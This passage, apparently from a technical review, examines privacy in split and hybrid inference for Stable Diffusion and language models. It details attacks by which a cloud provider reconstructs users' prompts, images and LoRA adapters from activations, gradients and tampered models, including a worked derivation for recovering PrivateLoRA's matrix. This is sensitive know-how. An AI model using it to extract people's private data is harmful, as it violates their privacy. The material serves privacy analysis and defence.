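Yan, Liu and colleagues tested the idea at ByteDance in *Hybrid SD* (2024). Their server ran 10 of 25 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a model about a quarter of its size ran the other 15. The combination had an FID of 13.75 (lower is better), compared with 12.22 for the large model alone and 16.71 for the small one. They reported a 66% saving in cloud costs, slightly more than the 60% of steps that the server no longer ran.

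Later systems made the server's share faster. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EC-Diff*, noticed that the predicted noise changes fairly steadily after the first few steps. Their server measures the change δ between two predictions and extrapolates, using ε + δ for the next step, ε + 2δ for the one after, and so on. After several guesses, it runs the model once to correct the accumulated error. With SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, a picture took 2.77 seconds, less than half the time the large model needed alone. Hybrid SD took 5.87 seconds and came almost as close to the large model's picture.

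In *RISE*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 ran the first 15 of 50 steps and the medium version ran the rest. This cut the time from 30.2 to 17.1 seconds with almost no change in quality scores. An SDXL pair was 2.1 times as fast as SDXL alone and did well on general prompts, but its score for legible text fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Huang and colleagues ran all the models on powerful desktop graphics cards and simulated the network conditions, so results on a laptop should be slower.

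All this saves the provider money but does little for the designer's privacy. In Yan and colleagues' method, the server must already have the prompt, because the encoded prompt makes up about 116 KB of the 148 KB it sends the device for each picture. They nevertheless write that the method avoids uploading user data directly to the cloud. In *Efficient Multi-user Offloading of Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), the server likewise collects many users' prompts and processes them in batches.

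The server could also finish the picture itself, because it has the prompt, the partial latent and the better model. These systems are designed to reproduce what the large model would have made alone, so the provider's version would probably look much like the designer's.

### Finishing with a personal model

Dividing the steps is more useful to a designer if the local model is personalized, because the server can then supply a generic composition and the device can add the style. Li, Yang and colleagues built a system like this in *Hierarchical Collaborative Fine-Tuning for Personalized Edge-End Hybrid Inference of Stable Diffusion Models*. In their example, the server receives the prompt "A dog" and runs the first 10 or 15 of 50 steps. Each user's device then finishes the picture with its own LoRA adapter, one as a sketch, another as a cartoon and a third as a painting. The prompt reveals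 the subject of the picture to the server, but not its style.

Users can also replace a style word with an invented one that has meaning only in the tuned models. Tuning then took 120 passes through the training pictures instead of 32.

For sketches, the system reached an FID of 145, compared with 240 when the server used the ordinary pretrained model for its share. Both figures are rough because they come from only 100 images, but the gap is large. For that improvement, users had to upload their adapters and a numerical summary of their style to a training server that combined them. Li and colleagues assign training and generation to separate servers and assume that the operators don't cooperate. A designer who doesn't want to upload an adapter can still finish pictures locally, but that arrangement scored 240.

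*CollaFuse* (Allmendinger, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) divides the training by step as well. Each client trains a private model for the last, least noisy steps, and all the clients help to train a shared server model for the earlier ones. To train the server model, a client adds noise to a picture up to the handover point, then adds more noise and sends the result to the server. It sends the added noise separately, as the label the server model must predict. The server can subtract this noise to recover the picture as it stood at the handover point, but it can't subtract the earlier noise, which the client keeps.

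The choice of handover point is a trade-off between picture quality and privacy. Clients that kept 200 or fewer of the 1,000 steps got better pictures than they could by training alone. At 200, a client did a fifth of the computation needed to train a full model in a federated system. But the fewer steps a client keeps, the less noise the pictures it sends contain. In tests on photographs of faces, Allmendinger and colleagues found that features such as hair colour were easier to identify when clients kept fewer steps. They offer no formal guarantee of privacy at any setting.

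### Language models over the internet

A language model can't divide the work with a single handover, because each new word depends on the words before it. In a U-shaped split, every word requires a round trip to the server. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured the resulting delay over an ordinary internet connection.

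Cunningham split the 32 layers of Mistral 7B between a local device and a rented cloud machine. The device's studio-grade graphics card ran the first two and last two layers, along with the tables that convert between words and numbers. The cloud machine ran the other 28. For each word or word fragment, the device sent 8 KB of activations and received 8 KB back. The local part needed 2 GB of graphics memory.

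Each token took 120 milliseconds, of which 77 went on the network, 26 on the local card and 16 on the cloud machine. The speed in tokens per second follows from a simple formula:

speed = a / (R + F)

Here R is the round-trip time in seconds, F is the time spent on everything else, and a is the number of tokens each trip produces. With a = 1, R = 0.077 and F = 0.043, the speed is 8.3 tokens a second. The same card ran the whole model locally at about 39 tokens a second.

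Cunningham used lookahead decoding, a form of speculative decoding, to raise *a*. The system guesses several tokens ahead, using sequences that appeared in earlier passes. The device sends activations for several positions at once, and when the results come back, it keeps only the guesses that match what the model would have chosen. The text is identical to what the slower method produces, provided the model always picks its most probable token.

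The gain was small. Each trip produced about 1.2 tokens on average, and the speed rose to at most 9.3 tokens a second. Code benefited most because it is repetitive. Creative writing is harder to guess, and at one setting guessing slowed it slightly because the larger messages took longer to process. In interactive sessions with a different cloud company, Cunningham reached 13 to 17 tokens a second, still less than half the local speed. The route matters more than the distance. Two companies rented out machines in Texas, but one sent all its traffic through Virginia, which cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

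The split makes more sense for a model too big for the card. Cunningham estimates that with a 70-billion-parameter model, the local part would need about 9 GB and the system would produce 8 or 9 tokens a second. That is roughly the same speed as the small model, because the network delay doesn't change and the server's extra work adds relatively little time. These figures are projections, since Cunningham tested nothing above 12 billion parameters.

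Cunningham's privacy argument also assumes that the provider does not have the weights of the layers on the designer's device. This will often be false, because anyone can download the weights of a public model, and the owner of a closed model already has them. The assumption holds only if the designer has changed those layers and kept the changes secret.

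## Reconstructing private material from the messages the server receives

Activations are meaningless to a person. Mistral 7B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers for every word or word fragment. Cunningham argues that recovering text from them is computationally intractable for anyone without the tables that convert words to numbers, but a provider usually has those tables and its own copy of the layers on the designer's device. Researchers with such a copy have recovered prompts almost word for word and training pictures in recognisable form.

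### Searching for an input that matches

The device turns a private input x* into activations h* by running it through its own layers, which together act as a function f. The server receives h*. If it also has a copy of f, it can look for an input that produces the same activations:

x̂ = the x that minimises D(f(x), h*)

D measures the distance between two sets of activations. The attacker starts with a meaningless guess, runs it through f and measures how far the result is from h*. Software then calculates how to change each number in the guess to reduce that distance. This is the same calculation that trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

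Suppose f(x) = 2x + 1 and the server receives 7. A guess of 0 gives 1, for a squared error of 36. The gradient of that error is −24, so with a step size of 0.1 the guess moves to 2.4. The next step takes it to 2.88, and further steps bring it close to 3, the private input. A real attack adjusts thousands of numbers at once, and the layers are far less regular than f, so the search can settle on a wrong answer.

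Text needs one more step because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. The attacker adjusts embeddings instead, without requiring them to match any real token, and after the search replaces each one with the nearest embedding in the model's table.

An attacker can also run public pictures or texts through the copied layers and train a second network, called a decoder, to turn the activations back into the originals. The decoder takes time to train but then works almost instantly. Its weakness is that it learns from public examples, which may be very different from the designer's work.

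### Why fine-tuning helps the attacker

In early research on split learning, the device's layers started with random weights that were never shared with the server, so an attacker had to work out the weights as well as the input. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning removes this obstacle, because both halves come from the same pretrained model. The provider knows the arrangement of the device's layers and their weights before tuning. With LoRA, it lacks only the small change that the adapter makes to those weights.

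An attack based on the weights from before tuning works only if tuning changes the activations little. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, called this the "Not-too-far" property and tested it on LLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They tuned the device's layers on computer code for up to 24,000 steps to move them away from the public version. They then tuned the split model on question-and-answer text and attacked it using only the public weights.

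They scored the recovered text by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the right order, with 100 for a perfect copy. The score was 93 without the extra tuning and 95 after 24,000 steps of it. They also attacked Vicuna, which other researchers had tuned from LLaMA2, and scored 96 using LLaMA2's weights.

This weakens Cunningham's case for fine-tuning the local layers of a public model, because the provider can reconstruct private material without identical copies of those layers. To prevent this, a designer would have to change the layers much more than ordinary tuning does, and the changed layers would still have to work with the provider's half of the model.

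### Pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 while fine-tuning it with DreamBooth and LoRA on four subjects: a toy duck (4 pictures), a dog (5), Elon Musk (20) and Tim Cook (20). They used a U-shaped split and usually cut the network after its first down block. The server followed the protocol but attacked the activations it received at about step 400 of training.

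The search attack started with a plain grey picture and adjusted it 20,000 times. Its reconstructions were about as good with the pretrained weights as with the device's actual tuned weights, so lacking the adapter hardly hindered the attacker.

Moving the cut deeper into the network, so that the first two or three down blocks ran on the device, made the recovered pictures less noisy and their features clearer. This is likely because the skip connections give the server additional activations at a deeper cut.

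The decoder that Wang and colleagues trained on FFHQ, a public collection of faces, was weaker. It reconstructed the duck and the dog poorly and the two men somewhat better, though the men remained hard to identify. A deeper cut did help against this attack, because it made the faces more distorted. A decoder trained on the private pictures themselves worked very well, but an attacker who already had those pictures would not need to reconstruct them.

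Unusual drawings may therefore protect a designer from a decoder trained on public pictures, but not from a search, which needs no similar examples. The subject still affects how well a search works. Brain scans, which have complex textures and subtle variations, were harder to recover than single objects with well-defined shapes. A line drawing of a coat is probably more like the duck than like a brain scan, although Wang and colleagues did not test drawings.

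The evidence for the four subjects is mostly visual and comes from a few pictures of each, so it shows that the attack can work but doesn't give a reliable success rate. On the scans, the researchers judged the search more effective because it recovered blurred but discernible structures, while the decoder's pictures were mostly black. But their measurements of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, favor the decoder, which scored 0.41 while the search scored −0.23.

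A real server could have an advantage that Wang and colleagues did not give their attacker. They assumed the attacker did not know the prompt, so they used padding in its place. Long prompts made the reconstructions worse. In an ordinary split, though not in Yao's, the server has the encoded prompt.

The server could also choose which message to attack. The device used each picture 100 times during training, and a diffusion model adds a different amount of noise each time. The server normally needs the step number to run its layers, so it can tell which messages contain the least noise.

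Qin and colleagues compared language models with image models and suggested that the "Not-too-far" property may apply only to language. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against that, at least for an image model tuned briefly with LoRA.

### Pictures recovered from deep layers

In networks without a U-Net's skip connections, a deeper cut should leave the server with less detail about the input. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) tested whether that loss of detail protects a picture. It attacked CLIP and DINOv2, which convert pictures into features for other programs to use. Some design tools use such a network to interpret a reference picture.

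Deep layers are hard to invert with an ordinary search because many inputs give similar activations, and most of those inputs look like static. DRAG limits the search to plausible pictures by generating them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each step, it predicts the noise in the current latent and removes it to estimate the finished picture. It decodes the estimate, runs it through the copied layers and compares the result with the activations the server received. It then steers the next step to reduce the difference.

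The table gives results for a 12-layer version of CLIP, scored by visual similarity, where 1 means identical. The middle column shows the best result from three earlier attacks at each depth.

| Cut after layer | Best earlier attack | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Splitting the model at a deeper layer reduced leakage, but much less against DRAG than against the older attacks. Even from the last layer's output, DRAG reconstructed images with a content similarity of 0.93, as measured by an image-recognition network. The images therefore preserved the subject better than the exact lines and textures, and Stable Diffusion may have invented some of the detail.

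The attack needs a suitable image generator. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, the visual similarity at layer 12 fell to 0.40, about the same as the best earlier attack. Their main tests used only 30 pictures, all from collections of photographs. They also gave the attacker an exact copy of CLIP's layers, which is realistic if the designer uses a public network without tuning it.

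### Prompts recovered from language models

Attackers have had more success with text. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) tested a simple version of the search, called ActInv, on ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 language models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. In every case the device ran the first five layers, and the server had an exact copy of them.

ActInv starts with a random embedding for every position in the prompt and adjusts them all together 2,000 times. Fan and Wang tested it on general questions, averaging 36 tokens, and on patients' messages to doctors, averaging 112. Precision, the share of recovered tokens that were correct, ranged from 95.7% to 100%. Recall, the share of original tokens recovered, ranged from 92.1% to 99.9%. The smallest Falcon3 model had the lowest scores.

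On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack took 7.2 minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, reconstructing the 200 prompts from the earlier example, a week's work on a coat collection, would take 24 hours. A provider with a data centre could do it much faster.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models of this type are almost surely injective, which means that two different token sequences never produce the same activations. "Almost surely" allows for exceptional weights that have zero probability of arising by chance. The activations therefore contain exactly the same information as the text, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) explain in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. This helps explain why the attack works so well.

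The theorem does not guarantee that an attacker can find that text quickly. Two different prompts might produce extremely close activations, which would make the search difficult. The theorem also applies only to the exact activations, so it does not guarantee recovery after the device has added noise. And it covers only sequences of tokens, so it does not rule out two different pictures producing the same activations.

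Słowikowski and Majewski measured how hard reconstruction is in an extreme case, where every layer comes before the cut. They took activations from the last layer of the small version of GPT-2, an older language model. Their attack recovers one token at a time by adjusting an embedding, finding the nearest real tokens and testing whether each one reproduces the activation.

With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts perfectly. Doubling the adjustments and testing up to 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5% and took about 28 seconds per token. Nikolaou and colleagues' own attack, SipIt, recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token.

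The attack recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors involved common function words. From a designer's prompt, it would probably recover "ferry" and "storm collar" even if it missed an "of".

An attacker can also check whether a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original. The attacker runs the recovered text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the ones the server received. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated difference was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong reconstruction than for a perfect one. A provider could therefore identify its successful reconstructions and spend more computing time on the rest.

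### What gradients add

During training, the server has gradients as well as activations. For a language model, the gradient at one position also contains information about the next word, because that word is the label. At the model's output, the gradient of the loss is:

g = (Σ_v p_v e_v) − e_next

Here e_v is the output layer's embedding of token v, p_v is the probability the model gave that token, and e_next is the embedding of the token that actually came next. The vector −g points towards e_next and away from the average of the embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The gradient changes as it passes back through the layers to the cut, but it keeps some of this information.

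In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much gradients help an attacker. In the October study, they tuned ten copies of GPT-2, froze them and attacked 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker could see the messages but not the labels.

The attacker first trained a simple decoder on 32 public passages. For each position in a private passage, the decoder listed the 32 most likely tokens. The attacker then rebuilt the passage from left to right. At each step, it ran partial versions through the copied layers and kept the two whose activations matched best. In the version with gradients, 16 of the 32 candidates came from the gradient at the previous position.

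| Layers on the device | Attacker's copy of them | Tokens recovered, without and with gradients | Whole passages recovered, without and with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public version | 97.39% and 98.29% | 43.13% and 55.51% |
| 3 | Tuned version | 97.81% and 98.72% | 51.41% and 66.13% |
| 6 | Public version | 94.20% and 97.38% | 13.71% and 37.77% |
| 6 | Tuned version | 94.81% and 98.27% | 20.23% and 58.55% |

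With six local layers and the public weights, using gradients raised token recovery only from 94.20% to 97.38% but nearly tripled the number of perfect passages, because a perfect passage needs 32 correct tokens in a row. If errors were independent, these accuracies would make about 15% (0.942³²) and 43% (0.9738³²) of passages perfect, which is close to the measured results.

Politis and Pappas checked that the improvement came from the gradients and not from the different mix of candidates. When they used gradients from the wrong passage, token recovery fell to 93.9%, slightly below the result without gradients. A simple method that used only the correct gradients recovered about half the tokens.

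Qin and colleagues had already combined activations and gradients in an attack called BiSR. They used a U-shaped split, with the first six layers and the last few on the device. BiSR first uses a trained decoder to produce a rough copy of the text. It then searches for labels that would produce the observed gradients, and finally adjusts the text's embeddings to match the activations.

The later stages matter most when the decoder's training data is unlike the private text. Qin and colleagues trained the decoder on news articles, then used it to attack a LLaMA2 model that they were tuning on code. The decoder alone scored 65 on ROUGE-L, gradient matching raised this to 83, and the full attack reached 93. Across three language models and five kinds of text, the full attack scored between 87 and 100.

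They also tested whether an attacker needs to know the sensitive names in advance. They trained a decoder on news articles after replacing the real names and dates with similar ones, and it scored 96 on the original articles. When they used generic tags instead, the score fell to 74. An attacker could therefore train a decoder on text with invented client names, as long as those names resembled real ones.

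For image models, the value of gradients is less clear, because Wang and colleagues' attacks used only activations.

### How much a deeper cut helps

Cunningham's results are much more reassuring. An attacker recovered about 59% of the tokens with two layers on the device before the cut, and about 35% with eight. The extra layers hardly affected speed, so Cunningham presents adding local layers as a way to trade a little performance for more privacy. But Fan and Wang recovered at least 92% of tokens with five local layers.

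| Study | Layers before the cut | Attacker's copy of those layers | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | 2 to 8 | None, by assumption | 59% to 35% of tokens |
| Fan and Wang | 5 | Exact | 92% to 99.9% of tokens |
| Politis and Pappas, without gradients | 6 | Public version of tuned layers | 94% of tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | All of GPT-2's | Exact | 67% to 97.5% of ten-token prompts, perfectly |

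The attacker's knowledge (third column) and method probably explain most of the difference. The choice of attack matters a great deal even with the same model and cut. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an earlier attack that trains a small network to guess tokens scored 43% on the average of precision and recall, while ActInv scored 99.5%. Politis and Pappas recovered between 1.7% and 58.6% of whole passages from the same cut in GPT-2, depending on the attacker's method and knowledge.

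The choice of model has a smaller effect. With ActInv, precision on general questions rose from 95.7% for the smallest Falcon3 model to 99.3% for the largest. Qin and colleagues found that models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words, leaked less than models that learn to predict the next word.

How much can be recovered also depends on the kind of text. Politis and Pappas used one simple decoder, without the search, on three kinds of writing. It recovered every token of artificial clinical notes, which followed fixed templates, but only 65% of computer code and 63% of Wikipedia text. A designer who reuses the same prompt with small changes may be producing text closer to the clinical notes than to Wikipedia.

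Cutting the model at a deeper layer has some effect of its own. In Politis and Pappas' tests, moving the cut from layer 3 to layer 6 reduced the share of passages reconstructed perfectly from 43% to 14% when the attacker had only activations and public weights. But token recovery fell by only three percentage points, so most of the imperfect passages would still be easy to understand.

Fan and Wang found a larger decline between two and seven local layers, where precision on general questions fell from 99.8% to 77.7%. But they used their smallest Qwen3 model and set half of the activations to zero, because the attack was otherwise too successful to show the effect of depth clearly. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much depth would help without a defence.

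More local layers make an attack slower and can defeat a weak one. They protect much less against a server that has a good copy of those layers, since SipIt recovered every test prompt from the last layer of GPT-2. The 35% that Cunningham measured applies to one attacker, so a designer should not treat it as an upper limit. With Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a deeper cut can make the search attack more effective.

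### Servers that break the protocol

A curious server can run all of these attacks on stored messages, using its own copy of the model. It sends the designer exactly what an honest server would send, so the designer cannot detect the attacks.

A malicious server changes what it sends, which gives the designer some chance of noticing. In one known attack on split learning, the server ignores the training task and returns gradients that gradually make the activations of the device's layers easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues left such servers out of their study because they thought the client could easily detect them. One likely sign is that the model fails to learn what the designer is teaching it. Yao's design avoids this attack because the server returns no gradients.

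Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, are less confident about detection. They studied federated learning, where each user downloads a whole base model and a LoRA adapter, trains the adapter locally and sends its gradients to the server. Although this setup doesn't divide the model at a cut layer, one of its risks also applies to split systems in which the provider supplies the device's layers.

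MineGrad uses the thin LoRA matrix that receives a layer's input. Each column n of that matrix has a gradient that is a weighted sum of the vectors y_i for all the tokens in the text:

gradient_n = Σ_i α_{n,i} y_i

In normal training, the weights α mix many tokens together. The malicious server alters the base model and the adapter so that in each column one token has a much larger weight than the others. It does this through the position encodings, the numbers a model adds to each token to mark its place in the text. Word embeddings usually contain values between −1 and 1, but the server adds values of about 100, in different entries for different positions. The altered adapter then picks out one position per column.

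The server knows how large the weight should be, so it can divide the gradient by that value, subtract the position encoding and identify the token by looking up the remaining embedding in the model's table. With a rank-4 adapter, the server can recover four tokens per layer this way, or 16 if it alters four layers.

Sami and colleagues tested this on models that classify text. For 16-token texts, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on three of the four models, and ROUGE-L was at least 91 out of 100 on the other. When the user trained on eight texts at once, the server still recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens. With 64 texts, it recovered 42% to 52%. Recovery was also worse for longer texts. When the model was an image classifier, the attack produced close copies of small photographs, but the researchers did not test it on image generators.

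The altered model performs poorly at its normal task because Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve its accuracy. A user could notice this, but the server may already have the private material by then. The attack needs only one round of training, and devices often train unattended.

A designer would therefore need to check the model before using any private work with it. With an open-weight model, they could compare the downloaded file's fingerprint with one published by the developer. They could also test the model on public pictures or text and look for unusual values, such as position encodings of 100. These checks should catch an attack like MineGrad if the weights have already been altered when the designer runs them.

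They offer less protection against a server that delays its attack. In federated learning, the server sends a new adapter every round, so it could send unaltered adapters during the tests and altered ones later, although it would have to change the base model beforehand. Sami and colleagues also cite earlier work on tampered models that keep their normal performance, so a simple quality test would miss the tampering. With a closed model, the designer has no independent copy to compare with the provider's file.

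## Keeping only the adapter on the device

A designer and a provider can keep all of the base model's layers on the server and only the adapter on the device. An adapter needs little memory, and the provider never receives it as a file. But the adapter alters the base model's calculations partway through, so the device has to return results to the server at every adapted layer. In PrivateLoRA, a system of this kind for language models, the server can calculate the adapter's weights from those results.

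### A small matrix between two fixed ones

A designer and a provider could divide ordinary LoRA, y = Wx + BAx, by having the server compute Wx and the device compute BAx. The messages would be large. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, x is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the adapter's result is just as long. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivateLoRA for Efficient Privacy Preserving LLM*, estimated that this arrangement would produce only 2 tokens a second. PrivateLoRA shortens the messages by building the adapter from three matrices:

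y = xW + xAMB

Here x is a row of numbers, so it stands to the left of the matrices. At rank 128, A reduces the 4,096 numbers to 128, M turns those into 128 new numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. A and B contain fixed random numbers and stay in the cloud with W. Training changes only M, which stays on the device.

For each token, the server computes u = xA and sends u to the device. The device computes v = uM and returns v. The server then adds vB to xW.

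Wang and colleagues adapt the query, key and value projections, three matrices in each layer that determine how much each word draws on the others. All three take the same input, so the server sends one message per layer and the device returns three. The device also holds the table that turns words into embeddings and the output layer that picks the next word, so the server never receives text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, all this takes about 265 MB of memory, roughly a tenth of what a heavily compressed copy of the whole model would need.

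Fixing A and B limits what the adapter can learn. Averaged over five benchmarks, the untuned model scored 58.3, PrivateLoRA 64.6 and ordinary LoRA 67.9. The gap between PrivateLoRA and ordinary LoRA was wider on school mathematics problems, where the untuned model scored 14.6, PrivateLoRA 25.1 and ordinary LoRA 35.7. Training A and B as well raised PrivateLoRA's mathematics score to 28.8, but the matrices in the cloud would then contain information learned from private material.

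### The size of the messages

Each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. The table compares the traffic for one token in a model with 32 layers.

| | Ordinary LoRA, divided | PrivateLoRA at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each message | 4,096 | 128 |
| Bytes in each message | 8,192 | 256 |
| Bytes per layer (one message down, three up) | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Bytes for all 32 layers | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |

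PrivateLoRA therefore cuts this traffic by about 97%. The device also sends the token's embedding at the start and receives the final activation at the end, which adds 8,192 bytes in each direction and brings the total to 48 KB per token.

### A speed estimate that leaves out the delay

Wang and colleagues report that PrivateLoRA generated 26.5 tokens a second with the 7-billion-parameter model. A flagship phone running a compressed copy by itself generated 8.1, and a data-centre graphics card generated about 37. With a 30-billion-parameter model, PrivateLoRA generated 12.9, compared with 16.7 for the graphics card alone.

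The PrivateLoRA speeds are estimates. Wang and colleagues assumed a 5G connection with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second and download speeds of 100, then divided the number of bits by those speeds to get a network time of about 4 milliseconds per token for the 32 layers. The formula omits latency, the time even a very short message takes to reach the other machine.

That omission matters because the exchanges have to happen one after another. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, which depends on the device's reply. At 26.5 tokens a second, a token takes 37.7 milliseconds, which leaves about 1.2 milliseconds for each of the 32 layers. Most of that goes on computing. The graphics card alone needs about 27 milliseconds per token, so less than 0.4 milliseconds remains for each exchange. With a round-trip delay of R seconds, the speed becomes:

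speed = 1 / (0.0377 + 32R)

| Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None, as in the published estimate | 26.5 |
| 4 milliseconds | 6.0 |
| 10 milliseconds | 2.8 |
| 77 milliseconds | 0.4 |

Cunningham measured the 77 milliseconds over an ordinary internet connection. *CryptPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a wide-area network with a latency of four milliseconds, which is very short for such a network. Even at four milliseconds, PrivateLoRA would be slower than the phone working alone. It would be faster only if the round trip took less than about 2.7 milliseconds, which is realistic on a studio's own network but unlikely over a mobile connection to a distant data centre.

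*Private and Personalized Like Your Own Smartphone* reports that a working demonstration produced 3 tokens a second, much slower than the estimate, and attributes the slowdown to the programming language, Python. A delay of about 9 milliseconds per exchange would also have caused it.

Image generation would be harder still. An image model with 30 adapted layers that runs 50 steps would need 1,500 exchanges per picture, which adds nearly two minutes of delay at 77 milliseconds each. If the model divides each picture into 4,096 patches, and each patch needs 1,024 bytes in each exchange, the total is about 6.3 GB. At the upload speed Wang and colleagues assumed, the device would need more than ten minutes to send its share.

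### Working out M from ordinary traffic

Wang and colleagues compare the three matrices to a pair of encryption keys, because neither M nor the pair A and B gives correct results alone. To test this, they kept a trained M but replaced A and B with new random matrices. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.3 to about 40.8, below the 45.3 it scored without tuning. Someone who stole only M would therefore gain little. But the provider has the matching A and B, and also knows M's inputs and outputs.

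A short derivation shows that this is enough to recover M. The server computes u = xA itself and receives v = uM from the device. After r tokens, where r is the rank, it can stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix U and the replies as the rows of a matrix V:

V = UM, so M = U⁻¹V

U has an inverse as long as the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no u is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose r is 2, and M has the top row (2, 1) and the bottom row (−1, 3). The server sends u = (1, 1) for the first token. The device multiplies it by M and returns:

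(1 × 2 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × 3) = (1, 4)

For the next token, the server sends (1, 2) and receives (0, 7). It subtracts the first input from the second to get (0, 1), and the first reply from the second to get (−1, 3). An input of (0, 1) picks out the bottom row of M, so that row must be (−1, 3). The server then subtracts that row from the first reply to get the top row, (2, 1), and now has the whole matrix.

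At rank 128, the server needs 128 independent tokens. Four prompts could supply them at about 36 tokens each, the average length of the general questions in Fan and Wang's tests. Each token passes through every layer, so the same tokens can reveal all 96 matrices, or about 1.6 million numbers. The first layer may need slightly more tokens because a repeated word produces the same u there and adds no information.

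In practice, the device rounds its replies, so the server gets a close estimate of M. In the 16-bit format that Wang and colleagues used, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. The error in the estimate grows when two inputs are nearly the same. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the server would divide the difference between the replies by 0.01, so a rounding error of 0.01 would become an error of 1 in M.

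The server can reduce this problem by collecting more than r tokens and finding the matrix that fits them all best:

M̂ = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀV

Some parts of M may remain uncertain because the designer's prompts rarely use them. Those parts also have little effect on the designer's usual work, so a copy could imitate that work well without them.

Training reveals M too. To get the gradient for M, the device multiplies each input u by the gradient for the matching reply v and adds up the results. The server supplies both the inputs and the reply gradients, so it can calculate the gradient for M itself. If it also knows M's starting values and the update rule, it can follow every change to M without solving any equations.

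An honest-but-curious server can do all this with the messages it normally receives. A malicious server could save time by sending a 1 followed by 127 zeros, which would make the device return the top row of M. Moving the 1 to each of the other positions would reveal the remaining rows.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows A and B might deduce M by watching several rounds of computation. They reply that the device is a black box to the cloud and could contain something more complicated than one matrix. A more complicated component would defeat the simple algebra, but they did not test such a system.

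### Reading the words

PrivateLoRA sends each token's embedding directly to the server. Wang and colleagues claim that the cloud provider cannot map these embeddings back to words, because the table linking them is on the device. This claim, like Cunningham's similar one, fails if the provider has its own copy of the table, which it always does when it made the model.

With the table, the provider can compare each embedding with every row and find the one that matches. LLaMA 2's table has 32,000 rows, so the lookup is quick, and much easier than the attacks in the previous section, which had to work backwards through several layers. The designer could tune the table as well, but a small change would probably leave most embeddings closest to their original rows.

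The provider can read the model's replies in the same way, because the device sends the server the embedding of each word it picks so that the model can generate the next word.

On their project page, Wang and colleagues concede that someone who knows the layers in the cloud can turn activations back into plain text. They suggest moving several of those layers to the device, but as the previous section showed, a few local layers give little protection against a provider that has a copy of them.

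PrivateLoRA provides "data locality", which it defines as a ban on permanently storing private data, or anything derived from it, in the cloud. A provider could obey that rule and still read every prompt as it arrived. The training files stay on the device, but training sends their text through the model as embeddings, so the provider can read that too.

### Copying a more complicated adapter

If the designer replaced M with a small network, the server could no longer solve for it with simple algebra, but it could still train its own network to give the same replies. This kind of attack is called adapter extraction. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one in November.

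The attack reverses the roles in the designer's case. A provider owns a private adapter and wants to tune it on someone else's data. The data owner keeps the data hidden but receives some results of the calculation and uses them to copy the adapter.

The data owner creates a new adapter θ̂ with the same structure as the provider's. The base model is public, so the data owner can run it with the new adapter and compare the results g(X; θ̂) with the values o that it received for the same inputs X. Training then adjusts the copy to reduce the difference:

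θ̂ = the adapter that minimises Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²

Xie and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-large, a language model they tuned to classify text. The provider's adapter had rank 4 and covered the last eight layers. They measured how often the copy and the original gave the same answer to new inputs. For comparison, they trained a model on the data owner's examples alone, with no information from the provider.

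| Information available to the data owner | Agreement on positive or negative reviews | Agreement on whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Its own examples only | 90.6% | 72.4% |
| Hidden representations | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| Logits | 93.2% | 66.7% |
| Logits, with 512 extra sentences | 97.8% | 87.8% |

Hidden representations are the activations that come out of the adapted layers, and logits are the model's raw scores for each possible answer. The results in the table come from a single training step with 32 of the data owner's examples. The two logit rows cover one of the two protocols that reveal logits. Xie and colleagues give a general figure of about 94% for logits, and individual results on the reviews ranged from 91.0% to 97.8%.

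On reviews, a model trained without the provider's help already agreed 90.6% of the time, so the sentence task is better evidence that the attack copies something specific to the adapter. Logits were much less useful on the sentence task until the data owner added public sentences as extra queries.

In the designer's case too, anyone who knows an adapter's inputs and can see enough of its results may be able to copy it. PrivateLoRA's server sees more than this data owner, because it sees the input and output of every adapted matrix and not just the result after eight layers. It has less control, though, because an honest-but-curious server cannot choose what the designer types. The percentages do not apply to the designer's case, because they measure agreement on a few possible labels. Copying a drawing style could be much harder, and Xie and colleagues did not test it.

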